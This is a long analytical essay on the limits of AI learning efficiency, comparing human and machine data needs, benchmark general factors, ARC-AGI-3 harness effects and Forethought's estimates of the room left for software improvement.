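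Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the single weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum explains about half of the variation. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight, and the weights are similar, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions.

This is inconsistent with a world in which tasks have nothing in common or no model is better than another. But a general factor could arise in two ways. In the essay's "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improving one does nothing for the rest, but developers work on all of them because customers want a model that does everything. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills and developers double their spending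 on each of them every year. Newer models will then outperform older ones on all ten, and the models' rankings on each skill will be almost identical.

Two features of the data make benchmarks more likely to agree on how models rank. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover models from many years, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The calculation of the general factor also fills in a model's missing scores from those of the models most similar to it, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

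A second, much weaker factor also points towards separate abilities. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but worse at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest are all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on programming agents. The essay takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since success in one area didn't bring exceptional mathematical ability. According to the essay, a better test would be to give models an unusual benchmark that does not appear in any training data and see whether the scores follow the general factor. But the training data are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model.

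Epoch AI's collection also has few specialised models, so it is poor evidence of what a specialist could achieve. The organisation warns that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch AI's general index despite being very capable in its own field.

### Evidence for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues base their worry about negative transfer on a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder. They also anticipate an objection based on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods relying on more computation tend to overtake methods relying on human knowledge of a field. They accept Sutton's observation but argue that a system can specialize in a field without relying on human knowledge of it. As computation grows, they argue, the designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins. The paper contains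 no experiments of its own, so the size of that gain remains unknown.

Developers of general learners also specialise to some extent. Prior Labs trains one network with 53 million weights to predict categories, another with 58 million to predict quantities, and a separate version to forecast over time. These tasks differ much less than tasks involving proteins and laundry do. If a single network could do all three jobs without drawbacks, there would be less reason to train three. Epoch AI's essay on benchmarks cites specialised programming models, such as the one that completes code in the editor Cursor, but describes the field as dominated by models that try to do everything.

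XGBoost's lead on the intensive-care records is the clearest case here of a specialised model beating a general one. A tree model trained only on those records did better than a neural network trained on a vast number of synthetic tables. But only the trained tree model is specialised, because XGBoost itself works on any table, so both methods are general. The comparison also ignores the difference in computing resources, which favours XGBoost even more, and it is weak evidence about fields such as language, where general models have displaced most specialised ones.

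### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies gives a generalist and a set of specialists the same total resources. TabPFN had two weeks of pre-training that the methods it was compared with did not. The convolutional networks were not compared with a model designed for tables, and Epoch AI's correlations do not account for resources.

A fair test would use a published rule for drawing tasks and keep the tasks themselves secret until training ends. Researchers would set a target performance and measure the total resources needed to reach it on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. One group would train a separate learner for each task. The other would train a single system, which could specialise internally, and would include the resources used for pre-training in its total. Both groups would put the same effort into tuning.

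If the tasks share no structure, both groups will need about the same total. If they share a lot, the single system will need less, and if they interfere with each other, it will need more. Plotting its total against the number of tasks would separate the amount shared across tasks from the amount each new task adds. The finite-energy argument depends on these two quantities.

The resources a learner needs for each new task matter most to a ceiling on learning efficiency when there are many tasks. The experiment would measure this only for the learners tested, so the result would be an upper bound on the minimum any learner needs under that rule for drawing tasks. A rule that produced more patternless tasks would increase the resources every learner needs.

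## Whether human learning is efficient in general or only on human tasks

The usual evidence that much better learning algorithms are possible is how little data people need to learn. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Brains are physical, so some physical process can learn these things from that little data, and engineers might be able to build another.

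How much this proves depends on why people learn so quickly. In the puzzle book, learner D needs no extra examples on doublings, but only because it expects them. If people resemble D, with inherited expectations that happen to suit human tasks, their speed shows how little data a learner needs once it has those expectations, but not that a better general method exists. A better general method does exist if people would learn just as quickly in worlds unlike their own. Forecasters use the comparison with people for computation as well as data, and often estimate that a human upbringing takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

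### Hiding the familiar parts of a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior expectations. They built a video game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, and they did not tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

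| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
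| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. With all the visual cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average presumably leaves out the people who quit, so it is probably too low.

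Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learns by trial and error, with an added reward for curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which people finished in about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The program needed about 4 million in both versions. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the inductive bias of its convolutional network.

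Unfamiliar textures therefore cut people's lead over the program from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. At the same rate of play, 20 minutes in the hardest version of the full game is about 60,000 actions, about 65 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. This remaining lead might come from general learning ability, but the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

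The program was also a 2017 design, and later ones need much less practice. A 2026 LessWrong post, which attributes most of the gap between people and machines to unfair comparisons, describes the program EfficientZero V2. After about two hours of play, it beats the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It does worst on games that require long exploration, where it helps to know things like what a key is for. On Private Eye, it scores 100, compared with about 70,000 for people.

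This evidence does not separate what people inherit from what they learn. People have to learn, for example, that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies seem to expect objects to hold together at two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Hiding the knowledge that babies acquire first slowed the players most. But the study compared only four kinds of knowledge, two of which mattered about equally, so the order in which babies acquire them would match the order of their effects on players by chance about one time in twelve.

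Prior expectations can also hurt. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

### How much more data language models need

In an interview at Google's 2026 developer conference, a leader of its Gemini models said that human learning is a thousand times as efficient as a language model's, because a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime while a model trains on trillions. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels are unreliable. It attributes the same joke about having twins to two different people, so the speaker may have been Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

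The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a larger figure in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so he calls the difference close to a millionfold. The LessWrong post starts from 100 million words by the age of 12 and gives 15 to 40 trillion training tokens for recent open models, a ratio of 150,000 to 400,000.

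These figures leave out almost everything people see, hear and touch. The LessWrong post estimates the visual part from measurements of guinea-pig eyes, which suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. Each human eye has about a million fibres, but the two eyes see much the same scene, so the post counts them as 1.2 eyes. Over 200 million waking seconds, that gives a 12-year-old about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

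| Estimate | Person | Model | Who gets more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini interview, words in a lifetime | 1 billion | trillions | model, about 1,000 times |
| Patel, words to adulthood | 200 million | tens to hundreds of trillions | model, up to a million times |
| Patel, all senses to adulthood | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | tens to hundreds of trillions | model, about 1,000 times |
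| LessWrong post, words to age 12 | 100 million | up to 40 trillion | model, up to 400,000 times |
| LessWrong post, vision to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | child, 15 times |

Counting vision changes the LessWrong ratio by a factor of six million and reverses its direction. Estimates that include the senses differ so much because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye should count. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 700 million bits by the retinal measure and learns almost nothing.

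Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post criticises, replied in the comments that the data humans get from vision should be compared with the images as well as the text in a model's training data. He and Patel also point out that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight matters directly. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If so, a blind child receives at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of the information in the text corpus. This is good evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain why people learn so well.

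Learning by blind people is weaker evidence that experience outside language doesn't matter, because blind people still move, handle things and get answers to their questions. Learners that choose their own examples can need far fewer of them, as in the example of the row of 1,023 points.

### Whether evolution counts as training

In the Gemini interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu objected to the thousandfold figure, arguing that evolution had already trained people before birth. The reply was that the "source code" is quite small. Patel makes the same argument with numbers. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, and the weights of a frontier model at terabytes. He concludes that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the quantities a learner tries to reduce), but that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

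The genome is smaller than Patel says. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can be stored in two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, that is 0.00006 bits per synapse. A newborn therefore can't inherit the strength of each connection, whereas copying a model copies all its weights.

But a small genome can save a learner a great deal of data. In the tasks with a single 1 among 1,023 points, ten bits are enough to identify that point, and a learner without them may have to ask for 1,022 labels. Biases also take up little room. Goldblum and colleagues cited a near state-of-the-art image network that fits in 2,240 bits of code, and the protein-coding part of the genome alone has room for tens of thousands of programs that size. So the genome argument rules out inherited weights, but it doesn't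 show that learning within a lifetime is efficient without inherited help.

The LessWrong post describes an experiment in which a short procedure for generating training data gave a language model a useful bias. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each generated by a random local rule, before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. This saving is far smaller than a gap of a thousandfold or more.

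An inherited bias doesn't have to be specific to human tasks. Patel mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that evolution's most important discovery was the brain's loss functions. The LessWrong post gives curiosity as an example of an innate reward that may be simple to describe. Agents rewarded for novelty have beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. Curiosity could help in almost any world, whereas a drive tuned to human social life would help mainly among humans. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

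Brain size is another possible explanation. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest current models, and larger models need less data to reach the same performance. Patel replies with the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives a language model's loss as the sum of a fixed floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the data grows. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 82% as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. Under the law's published exponent, that takes about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold reduction explains little of a thousandfold gap, though the formula describes one training recipe and may not hold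 for untried ones.

Patel also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the genome. Even if pre-training only makes up for evolution, a model shouldn't need so much data to learn each skill afterwards. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. The LessWrong author answers that models do learn some things quickly, such as a new notation from one example or an unfamiliar programming interface from one reading of its manual. They do this by using the text they are given, without changing their weights. How quickly a model learns a new skill therefore depends partly on whether the material needed to learn it fits in the text the model can read at once.

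The LessWrong author says that it is unfair to compare the 20 or 30 hours teenagers spend learning to drive with the billions of miles behind self-driving cars, because teenagers have had nearly two decades of preparation before their first lesson. Byrnes agrees, but says that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tested either claim. Byrnes expects a new algorithm that would save both data and computation, while the author expects most savings in data to require extra computation.

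### Puzzles made of human expectations

Chollet built ARC, his set of coloured-grid puzzles, around ideas that people seem to be born with. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) traces these ideas to the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler. Using them is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, but it does so only if the machine has these ideas too.

Most earlier programs read the grids in ARC puzzles as text. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each grid as a picture and placed it at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas, so their network learned that a shape is the same wherever it is and however big. The network had 18 million weights, a tiny fraction of a language model's, and never saw any text. It trained on 400 puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each, and then for about 70 seconds on the few examples in each new puzzle.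 It solved 54.5% of the new puzzles, and a combination of several such networks solved 60.4%, about the reported human average.

On ARC, a fairly simple bias towards how images are structured can replace most of what a language model learns from the internet. This suggests that people are quick at ARC partly because they have a visual system and a lifetime of visual experience. It doesn't show that the network learns as efficiently as people do, because the network gets 400,000 practice examples before the test and people don't.

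### One model, two scores

Until 2026, ARC puzzles were static. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduces small games on a 64 × 64 grid. As in Dubey's game, nobody tells the player the goal. The designers allowed only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents, and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for overlap, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

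The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Thinking between actions doesn't count. The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates this "action efficiency" with learning efficiency. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

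In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarise long histories. With it, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

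The 99.9% came from a lower reasoning setting than the 62.7%. At that lower setting, the standard harness gave 54.8%, a difference of 45 points. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and 35.2% without them. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut off the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that software from Nvidia similarly took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

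The model was the same in both runs, so a learning-efficiency score measures the model together with its memory. People play with their memories intact, so OpenAI's features match human conditions more closely. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Neither score accounts for the data a model trained on beforehand, which Chollet's 2019 formula would count. This omission matters because companies can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for ARC's colours while solving an older puzzle, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

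Astra's result weakens one form of the argument from human ability. A trained machine that can remember what it did now needs no more actions than people do to learn a small, unfamiliar game with fixed rules. People still seem to need far fewer words than machines before they can learn such games this quickly. But the games can't show whether people or machines learn efficiently in general, because their designers based them entirely on human expectations.

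### An experiment that would tell the two apart

A better test would use tasks that are equally learnable in principle but suit people to different degrees. For example, a screen could show 15 points in a row, with labels that switch from 0 to 1 at one of the points or not at all. There are 16 possible rules, and a learner can always identify the right one by seeing the labels of four well-chosen points. People should find this easy, because the points are in order.

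Suppose the researchers secretly shuffle the points once and keep the new arrangement for every later round. The switch happens in the hidden order, so the points that come after it are scattered across the screen. A learner that knows the arrangement still needs only four labels, but other learners have to infer it from earlier rounds. If the researchers reveal all 15 labels after each round, a learner can be sure of the full order only once the switch has fallen between each of the 14 pairs of neighbours. Each pair has a one-in-16 chance per round, so this takes 52 rounds on average, which is the minimum for both people and machines.

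People and several kinds of machine would play both versions with access to the same notes. One of the machines should receive the points as 15 unordered names, so that both versions are identical to it. If people beat that machine on the ordered rows but not on the shuffled ones, their advantage comes from expecting space to be orderly. If they also get closer to the 52-round minimum than it does on the shuffled rows, they have a more general ability to find structure.

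Adults may have learned at school to look for hidden orders, so the researchers should also test children of different ages. An advantage that appears only in older children would probably come from learning rather than inheritance. The tests would also need many kinds of hidden structure besides a shuffled row, sampled by a published rule, and the answer could depend on which kinds that rule makes common.

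## What estimates of the room left for better AI software assume

Anyone forecasting how far AI systems could improve their own software has to estimate how far that software is from its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates this distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from when AI can do all the research at an AI company. Combining that range with guesses about how fast research would then go, they estimate a roughly 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

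The room left for better AI software is the sum of two gaps in learning efficiency, one between the AI's training and human learning, and the other between human learning and the best learning possible.

### From an AI's training to a human upbringing

Forethought imagines an AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that training this AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the biggest lab could manage by the end of the decade. A human brain does something like 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so by age 30, after about 10⁹ seconds, a person has used about 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI therefore needs about 10,000 times as much computation (4 orders of magnitude) to learn the same job. Both computation estimates are uncertain, so Forethought gives a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

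The comparison treats one FLOP in the trained AI as being as useful as one in the brain. This roughly follows from how Forethought defines the AI. A lab with 10²¹ FLOP a second could run a million brains' worth of computation, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 researchers. That is close to the 900 each researcher would get from 30 copies running at 30 times human speed. Nobody has measured whether such an AI would be that efficient. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution had built into the brain before birth.

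### Seven ways to beat human learning

For the second distance, Forethought lists seven ways an ideal system could learn more efficiently than a person and guesses the size of each gain.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for each connection | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| Only relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
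| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination between individuals | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven | | 4–14 |

Forethought considers 14 orders of magnitude extreme and suspects that the list counts some gains twice, so it lowers the upper estimate to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude gives a total of 6 to 16.

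The fourth row accounts for three limits of the brain. Its signals travel slowly over physical distances, each synapse adjusts using only what happens nearby, and it can't reuse one set of weights in several places, as a transformer does. But evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while AI has to run on chips with limits of their own. For the fifth row, Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in computation. The sixth row is based on evolution searching blindly and leaving poor designs in place, such as a nerve that runs down a giraffe's neck and back up. The last row is included because people have to coordinate through language, while copies of an AI could exchange their internal states.

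The February 2025 figure of about 13 OOMs came from an earlier version of the same argument. Davidson and colleagues started from a hypothetical GPT-6 that would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which put it 5 OOMs behind human learning. They then added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on the brain, giving a range of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. The midpoint of the August range is 11. One OOM of the difference comes from assuming a smaller training run and the other from the lower cap, so the change doesn't reflect new evidence about how efficient a learner can be.

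### How much of the estimate is a better learner

The first three gains come from data and supply 2 to 8.5 of the 4 to 14 OOMs. The other four supply 2 to 5.5. One of those four, coordination, is about how trained systems work together. The remaining three improve the learner itself and supply 1.5 to 4.5 OOMs.

The largest item is more data for each connection. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. Forethought assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only one data point a second for thirty years, which is one for every 100,000 synapses. By the law's published formula, a network with about 250 million weights and 8 billion data points would match the loss of a network with as many weights and data points as the brain, using about 47,000 times less computation. This agrees with the 4 to 5 orders of magnitude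 that Forethought gives for this case. But the smaller network needs eight times as many examples as the person had, so it is less sample-efficient. Both networks use the same learning method, and the saving in computation comes from using more data.

The size of this gain also depends on what counts as a data point. The LessWrong post that compared children with language models estimated that a child receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual data by the age of 12. At four bits a token, that is six tokens for each synapse, not far short of the recommended 20, and most of the gain disappears. Forethought accepts that the brain's best balance could be quite different from Chinchilla's, but thinks it very plausible that the brain gets too little data, because animals don't live for thousands of years.

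The second gain comes at least partly from specialisation. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on study that helps with AI research, and probably much less, because some study time goes to subjects such as poetry and history. Suppose a person spends 2.4 hours a day on relevant study, 5.6 hours studying other subjects and 16 hours not studying. An AI that studied around the clock would gain a factor of 3 from the idle hours. Dropping the other subjects would gain a further factor of 3.3, but only because the task distribution gives those subjects no weight.

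The sixth gain is similar. Forethought suggests that, in the limit, AI could write knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it. For a known set of tasks, such a program is again a table of answers, and its usefulness depends on how well the designers know the tasks in advance.

Adding OOMs also assumes that each gain applies to all of a person's learning. At the top of their ranges, relevant data and better data together save a factor of 3,000. But if a tenth of a person's learning covers things every researcher needs, such as language and arithmetic, and better teaching material could not shorten it, then the two gains together could save at most a factor of ten.

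The guess of 3 to 300 includes demonstrations of work better than any human's. In its 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that developers have so far improved data mostly by extracting skill that already exists, for example by filtering web text or paying experts to record their work. To get examples better than the best people's work, AI would have to construct them itself, using scarce computation. If that computation isn't counted as training, the learner looks more efficient than it is, much as DistilBERT does when its teacher's training is left out.

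### Limits upwards and downwards

The OOMs in the second distance can measure either a limit downwards or a limit upwards. A limit downwards is how far the computation could fall while the AI stayed equally capable, which is the ceiling for a stated performance. A limit upwards is how much more capable the AI could become with the same computation. Forethought's figures are limits upwards. It thinks the limits downwards could be much closer, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

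An improvement of 6 orders of magnitude would reduce the computation needed to train an AI researcher from 10²⁸ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, about as much as a brain does in four months. An improvement of 11 orders of magnitude would reduce it to what a brain does in 100 seconds, and 16 would reduce it to what a brain does in a thousandth of a second.

The upward reading avoids that absurdity but is harder to test. If software improves by 16 OOMs upwards, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP produces an AI as capable as the old software would have produced with 10⁴⁴. Nobody can do a run that large, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the old software's performance across all 16 OOMs. The old software might also never match the new, however much computation it used. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with a fixed amount of text, one recipe's error levelled off however large the models became. If the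 old software's performance levels off below the new software's, the improvement in OOMs is infinite.

The first row of the table shows how much data the upward reading requires. A brain's 10¹⁴ synapses times 10⁹ data points is 10²³. A network with the same product but 20 data points for each weight would have about 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion data points. That is 1,400 times as much data as Forethought attributes to a person, so this gain isn't possible where there aren't that many useful examples.

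### Where the ranges come from

Forethought says its estimate of the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork, and that readers should trust its results to at most one significant figure. It also warns that by the time AI can do all the research, earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements, leaving less room than the model assumes.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader asked why a fundamentally better algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. Davidson answered that this row stands for all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people to guess how learning could improve on the brain and how large the gains might be, and then had others review the answers. He accepted that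 the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in his model. He still thinks the list is informative, because the search could have found no large gains but found several.

Lukas Finnveden objected to the top of the range. He pointed out that the seven upper figures add up to 14 OOMs, not the 12 the paper originally gave. (The February estimate also has a top of 12, so it probably contains the same error.) Davidson corrected the sum but kept the cap at 10. Finnveden didn't find 14 so extreme for a limit on arbitrarily advanced technology, and noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors began far behind what evolution had achieved. Chips still do slightly less computation per joule than the brain, and he estimated that physics allows about 6 OOMs more than the brain achieves.

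They also discussed the paper's main reason for doubting a high figure, the historical record, which was the only hard data either side offered on the range. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and Epoch AI found no much larger gain over any period. Finnveden observed that this is progress downwards, whereas the estimate concerns limits upwards. Davidson agreed that this weakens the case against a high upper bound.

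Davidson tested how much the cap matters by raising it from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%, while the chance of more than three years barely changed. The model's main quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress speeds up only while r is above 1. The model lowers r in equal steps until it reaches zero at the cap. From the median starting value of 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance. With 11 OOMs to go, progress therefore starts to slow after less than two, so raising the cap by a few OOMs changes the early years only a little.

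Two more objections concern the word "software". One reader disliked combining everything from training methods to running speed in a single number. Another pointed out that the definition includes data, and that much recent progress came from using up a stock of existing text that researchers can't find again. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about the subject. Data matters a lot here because the three data rows make up most of the upper end of the range.

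### Limits in other forecasts

Hardware limits have a firmer basis. In the February estimate, Davidson and colleagues used Landauer's limit, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per FLOP, a conventional chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs more than today's 10¹³. No comparable law is known for software. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so some program must be the best, but we can't infer from this how good it is.

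Other forecasters mostly measure the remaining room for improvement differently or don't estimate it. As Forethought describes it, the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, depends more on how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. It therefore estimates the work needed to reach one particular level instead of the ceiling. Forethought's model gives a roughly 20% chance that events would move faster than that scenario's median. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, at the other extreme, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

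In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord bases the limit on how long each round of AI building better AI takes, instead of on software. Growth can be faster than exponential as long as each round is shorter than the last, and this period probably ends when the rounds can't get any shorter. Ord also finds that progress approaching infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. His argument doesn't need a ceiling on learning efficiency, because the rounds take physical time whatever the AI is learning. It doesn't estimate how capable the AI would be when the rounds stop getting shorter.

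### How fast software has improved, and at what

Measured rates of progress may look like firmer ground than guesses about limits, but they depend on the task as well.

| Source | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2012–2019 | Accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet at classifying photographs | 1.7-fold |
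| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Performance of language models, counting only initial training on text | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Score on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 2023–2025 | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with later training included | 16-fold or 60-fold |

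All four hold performance fixed and measure how far the computation needed to reach it fell. They cover different periods and kinds of training, which could account for much of the spread. But the choice of performance level matters even within one field. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the rate found by Hernandez and Brown might change by about a factor of ten between an easy and a hard threshold. Larger computers soon allow even the old methods to reach an easy threshold, so the new methods seem to have contributed little. Gains in sample efficiency also vary. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues cites research in which sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the field and the threshold, a 1.6-fold to 5.3-fold gain each year.

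For the 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues model a system's capability as k log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the software. Across three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The factor is four using only Llama 2, where k is 0.20, and twenty using only Llama 3.1, where k is 0.12. If extra compute adds less capability, better software must account for more of the observed improvement.

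The same uncertainty affects estimates of distance up the capability scale. A rise of one unit corresponds to 2.2 OOMs of computation if k is 0.20 and 3.6 OOMs if it is 0.12. The formula also assumes that k is the same for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

The scale itself implicitly assumes a distribution of tasks. Ho and colleagues warn that it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. The weight of each kind of task therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks people have published about it, and a different collection of benchmarks could produce a different rate.

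MIRI takes each score on the Artificial Analysis index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction in training compute a year. Weighting the scores by the author's judgement of their importance gives about 60-fold, so the choice of weights alone changes the result almost fourfold. A newer model can also reach a given score with less training compute because its training material resembles the test, or because it does more computation when answering, and this method counts both as more efficient training. The author expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 38-benchmark paper, disputed the method but agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of catching up.

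These differences affect forecasts. At a constant threefold gain a year, 11 orders of magnitude of improvement would take 23 years. At sixfold it would take 14 years, and at sixtyfold about 6. Even this conversion is doubtful, because the rates describe how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, while the 11 orders of magnitude describe how much performance could still improve with a fixed amount of compute.

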